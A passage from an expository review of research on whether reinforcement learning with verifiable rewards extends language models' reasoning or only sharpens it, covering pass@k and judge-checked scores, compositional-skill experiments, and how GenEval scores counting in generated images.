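Pass@k counts lucky guesses in mathematics too, because it checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Language models do not guess uniformly, but a base model that catches up at k = 1,024 may owe part of its success to luck.

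Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions by hand. They looked at the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME, after removing questions that were easy to guess, they found sound reasoning on 5 of the 6 problems they could judge clearly. This is good evidence that the base model was not merely guessing, though the AIME sample is tiny.

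Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to check the reasoning at scale. They proposed a stricter score, CoT-Pass@k, which counts a sample as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning that leads to the answer) are right. An AI judge with 8 billion parameters read every solution with a correct answer three times, and Wen and colleagues reported separate results for requiring at least one approval, at least two, or all three.

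They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, they got the same result as Yue and colleagues: the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorized because they appeared after its training data ended.

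In one of their examples, the base model reached the right answer by luck. The problem asks about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, then put the crossing point of the diagonals in the wrong place, but still got the correct answer, 480. An ordinary pass@k test would count that problem as solved.

Reinforcement learning did not produce this lead in every test. On MATH500 and AMC23, the base model also produced sound reasoning given enough attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. On AIME, there was no clear gap at large k between Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and the distilled model it started from, even under the stricter score. Wen and colleagues suspect that distillation had already taught the starting model most of what reinforcement learning could.

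For programming they used ordinary pass@k, because passing a set of tests by luck is hard. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, up to 1,024 samples. Skywork-OR1-7B also stayed ahead of its starting model on the version they tested, and the difference came entirely from medium and hard problems. These results conflict with what Yue and colleagues found for other programming models, and lucky guesses can't explain the conflict. Different starting models and training recipes probably matter.

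Wen and colleagues also offer a theory of why rewarding answers alone should improve reasoning. Let c be the share of samples with correct reasoning, a the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is ca + (1 − c)b. Correct reasoning beats that average by

(1 − c) × (a − b),

and flawed reasoning falls short of it by c × (a − b). With c = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the average is 0.26, correct reasoning scores 0.64 above it and flawed reasoning 0.16 below. GRPO then makes the correct reasoning more common. The argument is sound if a is greater than b, but it describes sharpening. If c is zero there is no correct reasoning to reinforce, so the theory does not explain how a model would solve a problem for which it never reasons correctly.

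Rewarding correct answers also doesn't fully fix the model's reasoning. On training questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time, the judge typically approved the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. When all the answers in a group are correct, they get the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from.

#### How good is the judge?

The case for CoT-Pass@k depends on the AI judge noticing bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in known ways and giving them to three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used.

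| Solution given to the judge | V4-Flash accepted | Qwen3.6 accepted | Original judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the reasoning changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge. The two larger judges mostly reacted to whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed. The original judge also accepted most wrong answers.

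Requiring the judge's approval lowered the score at k = 64 by an average of 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 generation, but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that the score cannot settle whether reinforcement learning extends reasoning.

I would not throw out the AIME result entirely.

The damaged solutions contained small slips in otherwise good work by newer models, whereas the base model's errors in the published examples were glaring. Four judges also agreed closely on how much the stricter score lowers results for the Qwen2.5 generation, which includes the base model in that comparison, so they were evidently picking up something in those solutions. But without a judge that reliably detects bad reasoning, nobody can tell how much of the AIME lead comes from better reasoning rather than from answers that merely look more coherent.

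*Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows that the result can also depend on how an evaluator runs the base model. It used 50 hard problems, 192 samples each, and a judge that checked the reasoning. With its thinking mode off, so that it answered without reasoning at length first, the base model solved 5 problems. After reinforcement learning, it solved 26 in the same mode. But the untrained model solved 25 with thinking mode on, so changing a setting was enough to achieve most of the apparent gain. When both models used thinking mode, the trained one solved 30, and a lead of five problems out of 50 is too small to rule out chance.

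### Training for longer

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the argument is that earlier runs often stayed within one field, such as mathematics, and ended before the model had really begun to explore. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues (not the *Flow-GRPO* group) trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. *ProRL* reported that the trained model showed new patterns of reasoning and solved problems the base model did not, with the largest gains where the base model was weak. It also acknowledged that pass@k fell in some cases.

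The KL formula suggests one way longer training could help. *ProRL* kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with the current model. Each replacement lets the odds of success grow by another factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, a success rate of one in ten thousand would rise to 0.015 in the first round and to 0.69 in the second. A solution too rare to show up in a few hundred samples could become routine, and an evaluator would take it for a new ability. A success rate of zero would stay at zero unless learning carried over from other prompts.

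Yang retested the *ProRL* model and three others on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with one of the main training sets. Each model had 128 attempts per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per attempt.

| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
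| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

For the two smaller models, the loss at large k was statistically clear. The *ProRL* model fell behind between k = 12 and k = 63. The two larger models showed no clear loss, but neither still had a clear lead at k = 128. So on competition mathematics, long training did not prevent the base model from catching up. However, these problems are a poor test of *ProRL*'s strongest claim. Distillation had already made its base model good at mathematics, and *ProRL* reported the greatest expansion on tasks where that model was weak.

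Yang's results also weaken some of the evidence on the other side. Four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used appeared to fall behind their base models between k = 25 and k = 74. Only one of those crossings passed Yang's statistical test, and only narrowly. A test with 1,000 problems can easily miss a small loss, so the crossings may still be real. Either way, the trained models' leads of about 14 points at k = 1 had disappeared by k = 128, which is the more important observation.

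The token limit can change which model comes out ahead. Base models tend to write longer, less focused solutions, and evaluators mark an attempt wrong if it reaches the limit before giving an answer. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's base model ran out on 30.6% of attempts and DeepScaleR on 12.2%. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every k with that limit, but clearly fell behind at large k when both models had 32,000 tokens. A tight limit can therefore give the impression that training made a problem solvable when the base model only needed more tokens.

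To find out why trained models fall behind, Yang looked at the problems they could no longer solve. Training improved results on hard problems on average, and the whole deficit came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model never did. On these, the trained model nearly always finished its answer properly but kept giving the same wrong one, often the base model's own most common mistake. Yang then gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model, and it still failed on most of these problems.

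Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 samples each. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind, while a version trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. This agrees with the contrast Yue and colleagues drew between reinforcement learning and distillation, and extends it to much larger k.

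### Cases where the trained model keeps its lead

The best evidence for unlocking within a stated sampling budget comes from outside ordinary mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do and which a computer can check. The starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates what reinforcement learning added. Within 256 samples, the trained model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems and the starting model solved 85.7%. Only the trained model solved 33 of the problems, and only the starting model solved one. With 8 samples, the trained model solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256.

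These failures are hard to explain as bad luck. If the starting model had a success rate of only 1% on each of the 300 problems, it should have missed about 23 of them in 256 tries each, but it missed 43. Its true rate on many of them must have been below 1%. However, the gap narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, so the starting model might solve some of the 33 with more tries.

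Evidence from agents, which are models that use tools over several steps, is more mixed. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent whose best result in 2 attempts beat the base model's best in 16. That is a big gain in efficiency, but a base model that fails a task 16 times could still have a success rate as high as 0.17, and in mathematics the curves often crossed later than k = 16. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found more telling evidence in one category of tasks, where the trained agent was slightly worse than the base agent at k = 1 (33.5% against 36.3%) but about 4 points better at k = 64. Sharpening alone would produce the opposite pattern, but the effect is small and confined to that category.

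The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a checkpoint saved during pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When the same checkpoint first went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model. Thirty-two samples are too few to show that reinforcement learning added a new ability in the first case, but the comparison suggests that studies can disagree just because they start from different stages of training.

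The choice of training problems may also matter. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning left average pass@256 slightly below the base model's, while a curriculum focused on problems near the limit of what the model could already solve raised it above the base model's. This fits the idea that learning can carry over from problems the model sometimes solves to ones it never solves.

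Pass@k tests whether the base model produces the complete solution, but not whether it already has the component abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as one practical measure of what a base model can do, not as a definition of it.

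## When reinforcement learning combines known skills into new ones

A model can have every skill a task needs and still fail because it does not combine them. Suppose a language model has learned two operations on strings of letters. Function g writes a string followed by its reverse, so g("tea") is "teaaet". Function f deletes any letter that repeats the one just before it, so f("teaaet") is "teaet". The composition f(g("tea")) is "teaet". In the other order, g(f("tea")) is "teaaet", because "tea" has no repeats for f to delete.

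Here f and g are the component skills. To compose them, the model must first apply g, keep the result, "teaaet", and then apply f to it instead of to "tea". A model that performs f and g perfectly on their own could still skip a step and answer "tea".

Occasional errors on individual functions would also lower the score, but by a predictable amount. If a model gets each function right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should solve 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems. A much lower score suggests that the model has trouble combining the functions, or handling intermediate strings unlike any it has practised on.

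### Nested string functions

Both functions come from a set of 25 that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* to test whether reinforcement learning can teach composition. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as "func_16", to avoid revealing what it did. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers showed the model each function's code and collected the model's correct answers to problems that used one function. They then removed the code and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of those answers. Training a model on its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning. From then on, the model had to remember what each function did.

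For the second stage, they split the functions into two groups, trained the model on nestings from one group and tested it on nestings from the other. The model had so far learned every function in the test but had never practised combining them. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for the right final string and 0 for anything else.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
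|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems but fewer than 25% of two-function problems. It would have solved about 81% of those if its errors on the two functions were independent. Training on two-function problems closed much of that gap. It also improved accuracy on problems that nested more functions than any in training, from about 1% to 15% for four functions.

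Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems barely helped, so practice on such problems was not enough by itself. One difference is that reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, while rejection fine-tuning trains only on correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the errors on three-function problems. Before the second stage, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, for example by working through only one function, and over a third misread its structure. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function within an otherwise correct plan.

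They also compared pass@k before and after training for a model that had practised on single functions and pairs. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the base model shrank as k rose, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. On problems with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark mixing easy and hard problems can hide this kind of gain.

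The five-function result is good evidence of unlocking within a large sampling budget. But the base model already solved many two-function problems when it had enough tries, so reinforcement learning had correct compositions to strengthen on the training problems. The model seems to have already worked from the inside out, but unreliably. Training on pairs made it do this reliably, which then let it solve much deeper problems, so sharpening on one set of problems can produce unlocking on another.

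Some of the new ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on simple Countdown puzzles as well as on the string functions, and it solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on nested strings, with no further Countdown practice, raised this to 35%. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised it only to about 20%, and a model without the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely.

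*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used most of the same functions (24 of them) and added ten patterns for routing inputs between functions. Reinforcement learning again improved on supervised fine-tuning alone, across different depths of nesting.

### Arithmetic patterns missing from the training puzzles

In the string problems, the prompt states which functions to combine. Countdown puzzles are harder in this respect because the solver has to find the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used them to test whether a model can learn a combination that its training puzzles leave out. (This is a different Park from the one behind *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*.)

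They described each solution by its pattern, with letters in place of numbers. For example, the solution 8/2 + 5, which makes 9 from 8, 2 and 5, has the pattern A/B + C. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers, using no supervised examples beforehand. In the key experiment, they removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with all its four-number extensions, such as A/B + C + D and A/(B + C) + D.

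The base model could write expressions with these patterns, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the patterns on the right puzzles. It learned the three-number pattern first and the four-number extensions later. Training therefore mainly taught the model when to use expressions it could already write.

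The strength of this result depends on how thoroughly the filtering dealt with puzzles that have more than one solution. For example, the numbers 4, 2 and 3 make 5 both as 4 × 2 − 3 and as 4/2 + 3. A model could therefore get the reward on a puzzle built on the first pattern by using the second.

The trained models also did fairly well on larger puzzles than any in training. The smallest one solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. But some combinations were much harder than others with the same number of operations. The smallest model was right 88% of the time when it used a four-number pattern that divides one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time when it used one that divides a single number by a combination of the other three, such as A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues attribute this difference to the need to look ahead,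 because the model has to write the first number and the division sign before it reaches the complicated divisor.

### Chained mathematics problems

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics because the training set was running short of useful problems. As a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved during reinforcement learning, it came to answer about 75% of the training problems correctly in every sample, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such problems.

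Xu and colleagues joined easy problems into harder ones. Suppose the answer to one problem is 7, and another problem contains the number 1. They name the first answer X, replace the 1 with Y, and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." The model has to solve the first problem to get the number it needs for the second. The reward still depends only on the final answer.

After reinforcement learning on chained problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 28.1% after training on the same number of original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 40.7% and 29.2%. The benchmarks contained ordinary mathematics and science questions, not chained ones.

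Xu and colleagues also ran two controls on the 4-billion-parameter model. Putting two problems in the same prompt without linking them gave an average of 24.8%, worse than the original problems. Linking them but supplying the intermediate value gave 28.0%, no better than the original problems. So the benefit came from having to find and use the intermediate value, not just from longer prompts.

The gains were larger on chains of three problems, although training had included only chains of two.

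| Model size | Trained on original problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

This is good evidence that practising composition improves composition in realistic mathematics, but weaker evidence of a new ability. Models trained on ordinary problems already solved between 40% and 70% of the three-problem chains. The scores are also averages over single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the untrained models would have done as well given more attempts.

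### Failures without composed examples

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that reinforcement learning extended composition only when the supervised examples already included some composition. Their task is arithmetic modulo 11 (every result is the remainder after division by 11), with scrambled labels in place of the numbers. In some problems the model must find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number.

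Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on single problems with two to five steps. For one version, they also included two-part problems, in which the second part uses the answer to the first. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The version fine-tuned on two-part problems improved substantially on the longer chains. The other version did not improve, although it had learned to solve the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with the string-function results.

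Another of their experiments may explain why. A solver can work forward from the starting number or backward from the result. They fine-tuned one model only on forward solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on harder problems with six to nine steps. Its accuracy on problems that require working backward stayed at about 11%, while the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on both methods rose from 27% to 94%.

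With only eleven possible answers, random guessing would be right 9% of the time. The forward-only model therefore probably earned rewards, but mostly for lucky guesses, which gave training no sound method to reinforce. The same could have happened on the chains. These experiments drew eight samples per prompt, so guessing alone would produce at least one correct answer in 53% of groups. Rewarding a correct answer helps only if the model reached it by a method that also works on other problems.

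### Composition in an unfamiliar programming language

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports the strongest negative result. The experiments use arc-dsl, a small programming language for changing grids of coloured cells, with operations such as rotating, recolouring and cropping. The model sees three pairs of input and output grids and has to write a program that turns each input into its output and also works on pairs it has not seen. The main base model, Qwen3-8B, could not do this at all before fine-tuning.

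The depth of a program is the number of levels of nested operations. Some programs are equivalent to shallower ones, and Ma and Anand call these reducible. For example, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which the language can do in one operation. Even when a program is irreducible, the three examples in the prompt may also fit a simpler program, so Ma and Anand chose examples that ruled out simpler solutions.

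The choice of programs and grids made a large difference. Ma and Anand fine-tuned the model on 450 programs of depth one and 100 of depth two, then measured the share of new depth-two tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts. It solved 18.3% with irreducible programs and carefully chosen grids, 6.9% with irreducible programs and ordinary grids, and less than 1% with reducible programs. With 250 good depth-two examples instead of 100, it solved 33.6%.

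Reinforcement learning added very little to a model fine-tuned only on depth-one programs. With each of four GRPO configurations, the trained model solved at most 1% of depth-two tasks in 64 attempts per task. Before reinforcement learning, Ma and Anand had also drawn 512 programs from such a model for each of 500 depth-two tasks, and none was correct. Those 256,000 failures put the average success rate below about one in 85,000. At that rate, drawing 64 programs for each of 500 training tasks would produce less than one correct program on average, so training had almost no correct programs to reward.

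But reinforcement learning also did little when correct programs were available. One model fine-tuned on depth-two examples solved 20.4% of depth-two tasks in 64 attempts. GRPO raised this by 2.1 percentage points, but the gain had disappeared by 512 attempts. A stronger starting model, which solved 35.2%, showed no detectable gain at any number of attempts. No starting model improved detectably on programs of depth three or four.

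Ma and Anand tried giving partial credit for correct pieces of a program or for matching some of the grids, and neither helped. They also found that GRPO raised the log-probability of incorrect programs three times as fast as that of correct ones, so in this experiment it was not even sharpening the model effectively.

### How often a sample earns a reward

The failed run from depth-one programs suggests that reinforcement learning can extend composition only if the model sometimes composes correctly during training. *Primitives and Paths* tested this by preparing several versions of the same models and giving them all the same reinforcement learning.

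The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem uses two to four operations, including both F and G. A program checks every intermediate string as well as the final answer, so guessing the final answer correctly is not enough to get a reward.

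All the models in the table below could perform F and G separately with near-perfect accuracy. They differed in how many composed examples their supervised fine-tuning included. Each entry gives single-attempt accuracy on new compositions before and after reinforcement learning.

| Composed examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
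| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The two Qwen models had mastered both component skills, but they learned nothing from reinforcement learning without composed examples. A hundred such examples were enough for them to learn from it.

Gemma is only an apparent exception. It solved none of the 150 test problems before reinforcement learning and scored 48% afterwards, but the training logs contain at least one success in 64 tries for 6 of the 2,000 training prompts. If the test problems were equally hard, there was a 64% chance that it would solve none of them, so its zero on the test set did not mean that it would earn no reward in training. To predict whether reinforcement learning will work, an evaluator should therefore sample many of the training prompts as well.

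Other versions of the models had learned F alone but not G. With 300 composed examples, they solved between 0.1% and 0.5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%. They still almost never performed G correctly when asked for it alone. They had learned to use G only as part of a composition. Testing component skills separately can therefore miss a skill the model has. *Primitives and Paths* also acknowledges that such tests have not yet been shown to improve predictions beyond measuring how often the model solves the whole problem.

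These experiments support the reward explanation well. All nine versions with some success on the test problems improved, and of the nine with none, only Gemma improved. The models were small and the task was artificial, but all the versions received the same reinforcement learning, unlike models compared across separate studies.

### Practising the parts or the whole

Even when rewards are available, they may be for the wrong thing. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares practice on single operations with practice on sequences of them. The tasks use data structures such as arrays and search trees, which are ways of organizing information in a computer. In a single-operation task, the model might insert 4 at a certain position in a list. In a composed task, it makes several insertions and deletions in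 a row and then gives the final list.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single operations or sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences, especially when the model had to switch between inserting and deleting. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and largely maintained or improved it on single operations. The same difference appeared in a small test in which models had to call several software tools to answer one request.

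The difference was largest when the model had to work out several branches separately and then merge the results. The model trained on single operations stayed nearly perfect on them but quickly fell to almost zero on the full task as the inputs grew.

He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let ε be the error rate on single operations. They prove that

chance of failing the composed task ≤ C × ε,

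where C measures how well single-operation practice covers the situations that come up in composed tasks. To find C, take each situation, divide the expected number of times it occurs in a correct solution by its frequency in practice, and use the largest result. If practice matches the composed task perfectly, C equals the number of steps. With an error rate of 2% and 30 steps, the bound is then 60%, and independent errors would actually cause failure 45% of the time. If some intermediate states are rare in practice, C is larger and the bound can become useless. When the model has to choose among several available branches, a situation that single-operation practice never contains, there is no guarantee at all.

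Conversely, if a model cannot recover from an early mistake, it must usually get the first step right in order to usually complete the whole sequence. Practising the whole sequence therefore also tests at least some of its steps.

This agrees with the string-function experiment, where reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach nesting. It also helps explain an earlier negative result from *OMEGA* (2025), where models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but did not reliably solve problems that needed both. Training on the skills separately did little to reward combining them.

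### Depth and pretraining

Depth of composition matters partly because it changes how often a model earns a reward. Suppose a model solves one-step problems perfectly but has only a 20% chance of getting each additional step right. It would solve 20% of two-step problems, 4% of three-step problems and 0.8% of four-step problems. With 16 samples per prompt, its chance of at least one success would be 97% for two steps, 48% for three and 12% for four. Starting with two-step problems would therefore give it frequent rewards, and the improved success rate could then make longer problems trainable.

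This may partly explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded without composed examples while Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not. The string-function training started with two functions and used 16 samples per prompt, while the modular arithmetic training started with chains of three to five parts and used eight samples. In *Composition-RL*, training on single problems, then chains of two, then chains of three raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 36.4%, compared with 29.8% for training on chains of three alone. The gradual version also involved more training, however, so the order of the problems may not account for the whole difference.

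Ma and Anand think it more likely that pretraining had already prepared the models in the successful studies. Llama 3.1 had probably seen many nested function calls in ordinary code, even though it had never seen these 25 functions under these names. Their own task used a language in which the base model had no initial ability. They repeated the main experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and got much the same result as with Qwen, so the choice of model family does not explain the disagreement.

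Pretraining exposure probably matters, but the pretraining data need not contain the finished compositions. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained their own model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Rejection fine-tuning improved results at first and then levelled off, much as it had on the string functions. However, the pretraining data consisted of chains, so the model had already practised doing one step after another.

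Pretraining and supervised examples may both work by making the first correct compositions frequent enough to reward. That would explain why Gemma needed no composed examples and the Qwen models did. It would also reconcile the successes in the string-function and Countdown experiments with the failures in modular arithmetic and in arc-dsl from depth-one programs.

The evidence suggests that, when the reward depends only on a correct result, reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills only if the model sometimes produces a genuine composition during training and the training problems require composition. These conditions are not sufficient, since the arc-dsl model that had seen depth-two programs met both and still gained almost nothing. A shortage of samples is not a good explanation for that result, because Ma and Anand drew 64 per prompt, more than Yuan and colleagues did.

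One remaining difference is that the prompt in the string problems names the functions and their order, while in arc-dsl the model has to discover which of 119 operations to combine. In the string problems, the model can also write down each intermediate string, so every step is a familiar single-function problem. In the main arc-dsl experiments, the model wrote the program without reasoning first. Ma and Anand also tried starting from examples with written reasoning, which did not change the result, but those explanations were synthetic and did not include trying an idea and abandoning it.

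Reinforcement learning worked on Countdown, which also requires discovery, so the need for discovery alone cannot explain the failure in arc-dsl. But Countdown has only four operations, all familiar from pretraining. None of these studies varied familiarity and the need for discovery separately while holding the initial success rate fixed. Doing so would show whether reinforcement learning fails in arc-dsl because the language is new, because there are too many combinations to search, or because of something else in the training.

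## How counting in generated images is scored

In the string and arithmetic tasks, a program could check an answer by comparing it with the correct one. A picture of four giraffes contains no written answer, so a person or another model has to decide which shapes are giraffes and count them. Any mistakes carry over into the success rate, the pass@k curve or the reward.

### One prompt through GenEval

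*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is one of the most popular tests of image generators. Its 553 prompts cover six skills: drawing one object, two different objects, a given number of objects, an object of a given colour, two objects in given relative positions, and two objects with different colours. Eighty prompts test counting. Each follows the template "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s", where the number is "two", "three" or "four" and the object is one of 80 everyday objects. The object names come from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train object detectors.

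GenEval tests counting with prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". The generator makes four pictures for this prompt. In each one, a detector called Mask2Former outlines every object it recognizes and gives each outline a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval discards outlines with a confidence below 0.9 and counts the remaining giraffes. The picture passes if there are exactly four and fails otherwise. The counting score is the share of pictures that pass across all the counting prompts.

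Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector outlines five, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.62. GenEval leaves out the 0.62 outline and counts four, so the picture passes. This is a mistake if the fifth outline is a giraffe standing behind the others rather than a stray patch of fur.

The cutoff for the other skills is 0.3. On counting prompts, that setting left too many outlines, especially where objects overlapped, so Ghosh and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best matched people's judgements. Raising it to 0.9 increased Cohen's kappa from 0.37 to 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. At 0.9, the detector agreed with people on about 82% of counting pictures, while people agreed with each other on about 90%.

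GenEval requires an exact match on counting prompts, so five giraffes do not pass as four. Ghosh and colleagues set no upper limit "for all but the counting task", so three books and two laptops satisfy "a photo of a book and a laptop". Some later papers describe GenEval's rule as "at least the requested number" without making the exception for counting. When Zhang and Liu rescored their pictures with an exact rule for every skill, the base model's score on two-object prompts fell from 78% to 50%, but the counting scores did not change. A lenient rule therefore does not explain the rise in counting from 55% to 94%.

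In 2023, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 35% on counting, slightly below the 37% scored by searching a huge collection of existing images for the prompt. The best generator tested, IF-XL, scored 66%. Scores have risen since. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists 73% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 85% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 89% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image, and reports 94% for its own modified version of Qwen-Image.

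### An ageing detector

As image generators improved, GenEval's scores agreed less with human judgements. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge pictures that eight generators made from all 553 prompts. For six generators, people also judged pictures made from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, which brought the total to 14 sets of pictures. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 judgements.

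| Generator, original prompts | GenEval score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap reached 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, far more than the 2 or 3 points of improvement typically claimed for new generators. Gemini scored below Bagel and Qwen-Image on GenEval, but people ranked it first. With the longer prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's pictures, so the test can show almost no further improvement.

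Kamath and colleagues trace the problem to COCO, the set of photographs used to train the detector. Dining tables in COCO usually have people or chairs around them and are usually photographed from above. When Bagel drew a dining table in a different setting, the detector labelled it a bench. It also labelled a correctly drawn toothbrush above a bus as a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO appear in bathrooms and birds appear in the sky.

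These gaps combine all six skills, so we can't use them to work out how far off the counting scores are. Some of the error comes from GenEval's rules for position and colour, which do not affect counting. But a detector that fails to recognize an object will miscount, and because the count must match exactly, one miss is enough to fail a correct picture. One miss can also pass an incorrect picture, for example if the prompt asked for four objects, the generator drew five and the detector found four.

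### Several numbers in one prompt

Compositional counting means following a prompt that gives different numbers, colours or relations to several types of object, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Getting the total right is not enough. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, give the example of a request for three cats and two dogs that produces five cats and no dogs. The total of five is correct, but the cats are off by 2/3 of the requested number and the dogs by all of it. Scoring each type separately gives

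1 − (2/3 + 1) / 2 = 1/6.

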